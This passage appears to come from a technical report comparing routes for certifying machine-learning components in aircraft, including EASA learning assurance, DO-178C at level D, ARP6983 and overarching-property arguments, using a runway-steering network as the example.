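EASA also expects explanations suited to engineers and to pilots, and recorded data for safety monitoring and accident investigations. The GE team describes its use of the overarching properties as primarily a design-time technique, but EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, suggests asking applicants how they will detect degraded performance and changes in the data after deployment. For instance, if airports adopted a new style of runway marking, qualification data that represented operating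 conditions at approval might no longer do so.

EASA classifies AI systems by the human's role, on a scale separate from the DAL. At Level 1, AI assists people; at Level 2, it cooperates with them and may act under their oversight; at Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention. The GE team considered the runway system both at Level 2, where a pilot can override it, and at Level 3, with no pilot available. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so at Level 2 an applicant would have to show that a pilot could notice a wrong steering command in time to correct it.

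EASA's AI standards are still proposals, not final rules. The agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal sets general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation.

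EASA's concept papers guide early applicants while the rules are being prepared. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules or logic) and Level 3. It invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The pilotless version of the runway system therefore falls under draft guidance.

The runway system's DAL is a bigger obstacle. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications whose machine-learning parts include no level A or B items. An applicant cannot have a network's level reduced just because the network is a small part of a larger system. EASA has handled early applications through project-specific conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but no source confirms that EASA granted them.

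### Fitting a network into DO-178C

At DO-178C level D, the lowest safety-relevant level, an applicant may not need a new process. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) argue that a frozen network can satisfy every objective for that level if developers organize the work in a particular way.

Their method moves training out of the software process. System engineers train the network and hand the finished model to the software team, which treats its arithmetic as low-level requirements and writes code from it. The weights still cannot be traced to the functions they serve, but the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage do not apply at level D. The software team must still show that its tests cover the high-level requirements, which it can do with ordinary methods.

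Dmitriev and colleagues also decide not to classify the weights as a parameter data file, the DO-178C category for configuration tables and databases. Doing so would require verifying all the behavior that results from the file's contents, which they consider impossible for a large network. Classifying the weights as part of a design model avoids that objective, but developers still cannot fully verify the network's behavior.

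This arrangement also takes away the value of another DO-178C objective, the check that high-level software requirements comply with the system requirements. Here one set of requirements serves as both, so Dmitriev and colleagues count the objective as implicitly satisfied. In a conventional project, a difference between the two documents can reveal a mistake. With only one document, an omission such as the runway network's missing position requirement has to be found some other way.

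The analysis is still useful because it shows an applicant exactly which objectives a network can meet today and why that depends on the assurance level. Dmitriev and colleagues concede that structural coverage is not enough for a network and that developers need additional activities to detect unintended functions. At level D, the standard requires little evidence of that kind from any applicant.

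The group later applied its method to a network that detects and classifies airport signs, and extended the case to level C by using two dissimilar networks. Like the three runway channels, this extension depends on the networks making different mistakes.

### Who has to justify what

The routes differ most in who has to explain why the evidence is enough.

| Route | Who justifies the evidence as sufficient | Main evidence | Levels addressed | Status in October 2026 |
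|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overarching properties | The applicant | Arguments, with support for each premise | Incomplete examples at D and A | Under consideration |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | The standards committee, if regulators recognize its work | Objectives for data, training, verification and implementation | C and D | Draft |
| EASA learning assurance | EASA, through its objectives | Similar, with explainability and human factors | Initially excludes A and B | Proposed rules and draft guidance |
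| DO-178C as adapted by Dmitriev and colleagues | The existing standard, plus the applicant's case for the workflow | Reviews and tests against high-level requirements | D, later C | Accepted standard, research adaptation |
| FAA issue paper | The applicant and the FAA together | Network description, training record and test results | D in the Collins case | One means of compliance agreed |

A property argument puts the heaviest burden on the applicant but lets them leave out activities that add nothing for a particular network. A weak property argument endangers one product, unless other applicants copy it, whereas a weak objective in a standard could leave the same flaw in every network approved under that standard.

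Fixed objectives should make assessors' decisions more repeatable. Two assessors can easily agree on whether a team kept its training and test images separate. But they may disagree about whether the images are representative or the network generalizes "sufficiently", and both ARP6983 and learning assurance depend on such judgments. No published experiment compares how consistently assessors decide under the different routes. Consistent decisions could still be wrong, since assessors could all agree that a team had met every objective and approve a network that fails in glare.

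Repeatability also has commercial value. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the FAA and EASA do not agree on a common process, applicants may have to certify the same network twice, at a cost that could keep it off the market. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the two agencies agreed in June 2026 to work on harmonizing approval pathways for advanced technologies. The commitments he lists include flight deck automation but not the overarching properties. A shared standard would fit that aim better than arguments each applicant writes from scratch.

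### Using a process standard as evidence

An applicant can combine a process-based route with a property argument. Anyone who uses the overarching properties must define and follow a process for ensuring that the product has them, and ARP6983 or learning assurance could be that process. The applicant would then cite the results of that process as evidence for particular premises in the argument.

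For the runway network, records of each training run would support premise B1, that developers trained it on the intended data. Checks on the test images' coverage would support premise B2, that the qualification data represent the operating conditions. Tests of the trained and deployed versions would support premises B3 and B4, that the component meets its requirements.

ARP6983 would provide less support for other premises. Its first issue excludes information security, so applicants would have to supplement ordinary data-quality checks with evidence for A3, the premise that nobody has planted malicious examples in the training data. The standard would also provide little support for C1, the premise that the safety assessment has identified every failure condition. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the system-level safety assessment stays largely the same, with some additional considerations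 for machine learning.

The ADIMA project tried both approaches on its equipment-recognition system. The team followed EASA's process and found that many of its objectives did not apply, because they concern how people work with AI. The team found the system's open defeaters through the property arguments instead.

The committee excluded level A from ARP6983, so an applicant at that level could carry out the activities in ARP6983 voluntarily but could not cite compliance as sufficient. The applicant would have to explain what each activity shows about the finished network and add stronger evidence where a level C process falls short. This explanation would also answer the FAA's objection to relying on process, because each activity would have to support a claim about the product.
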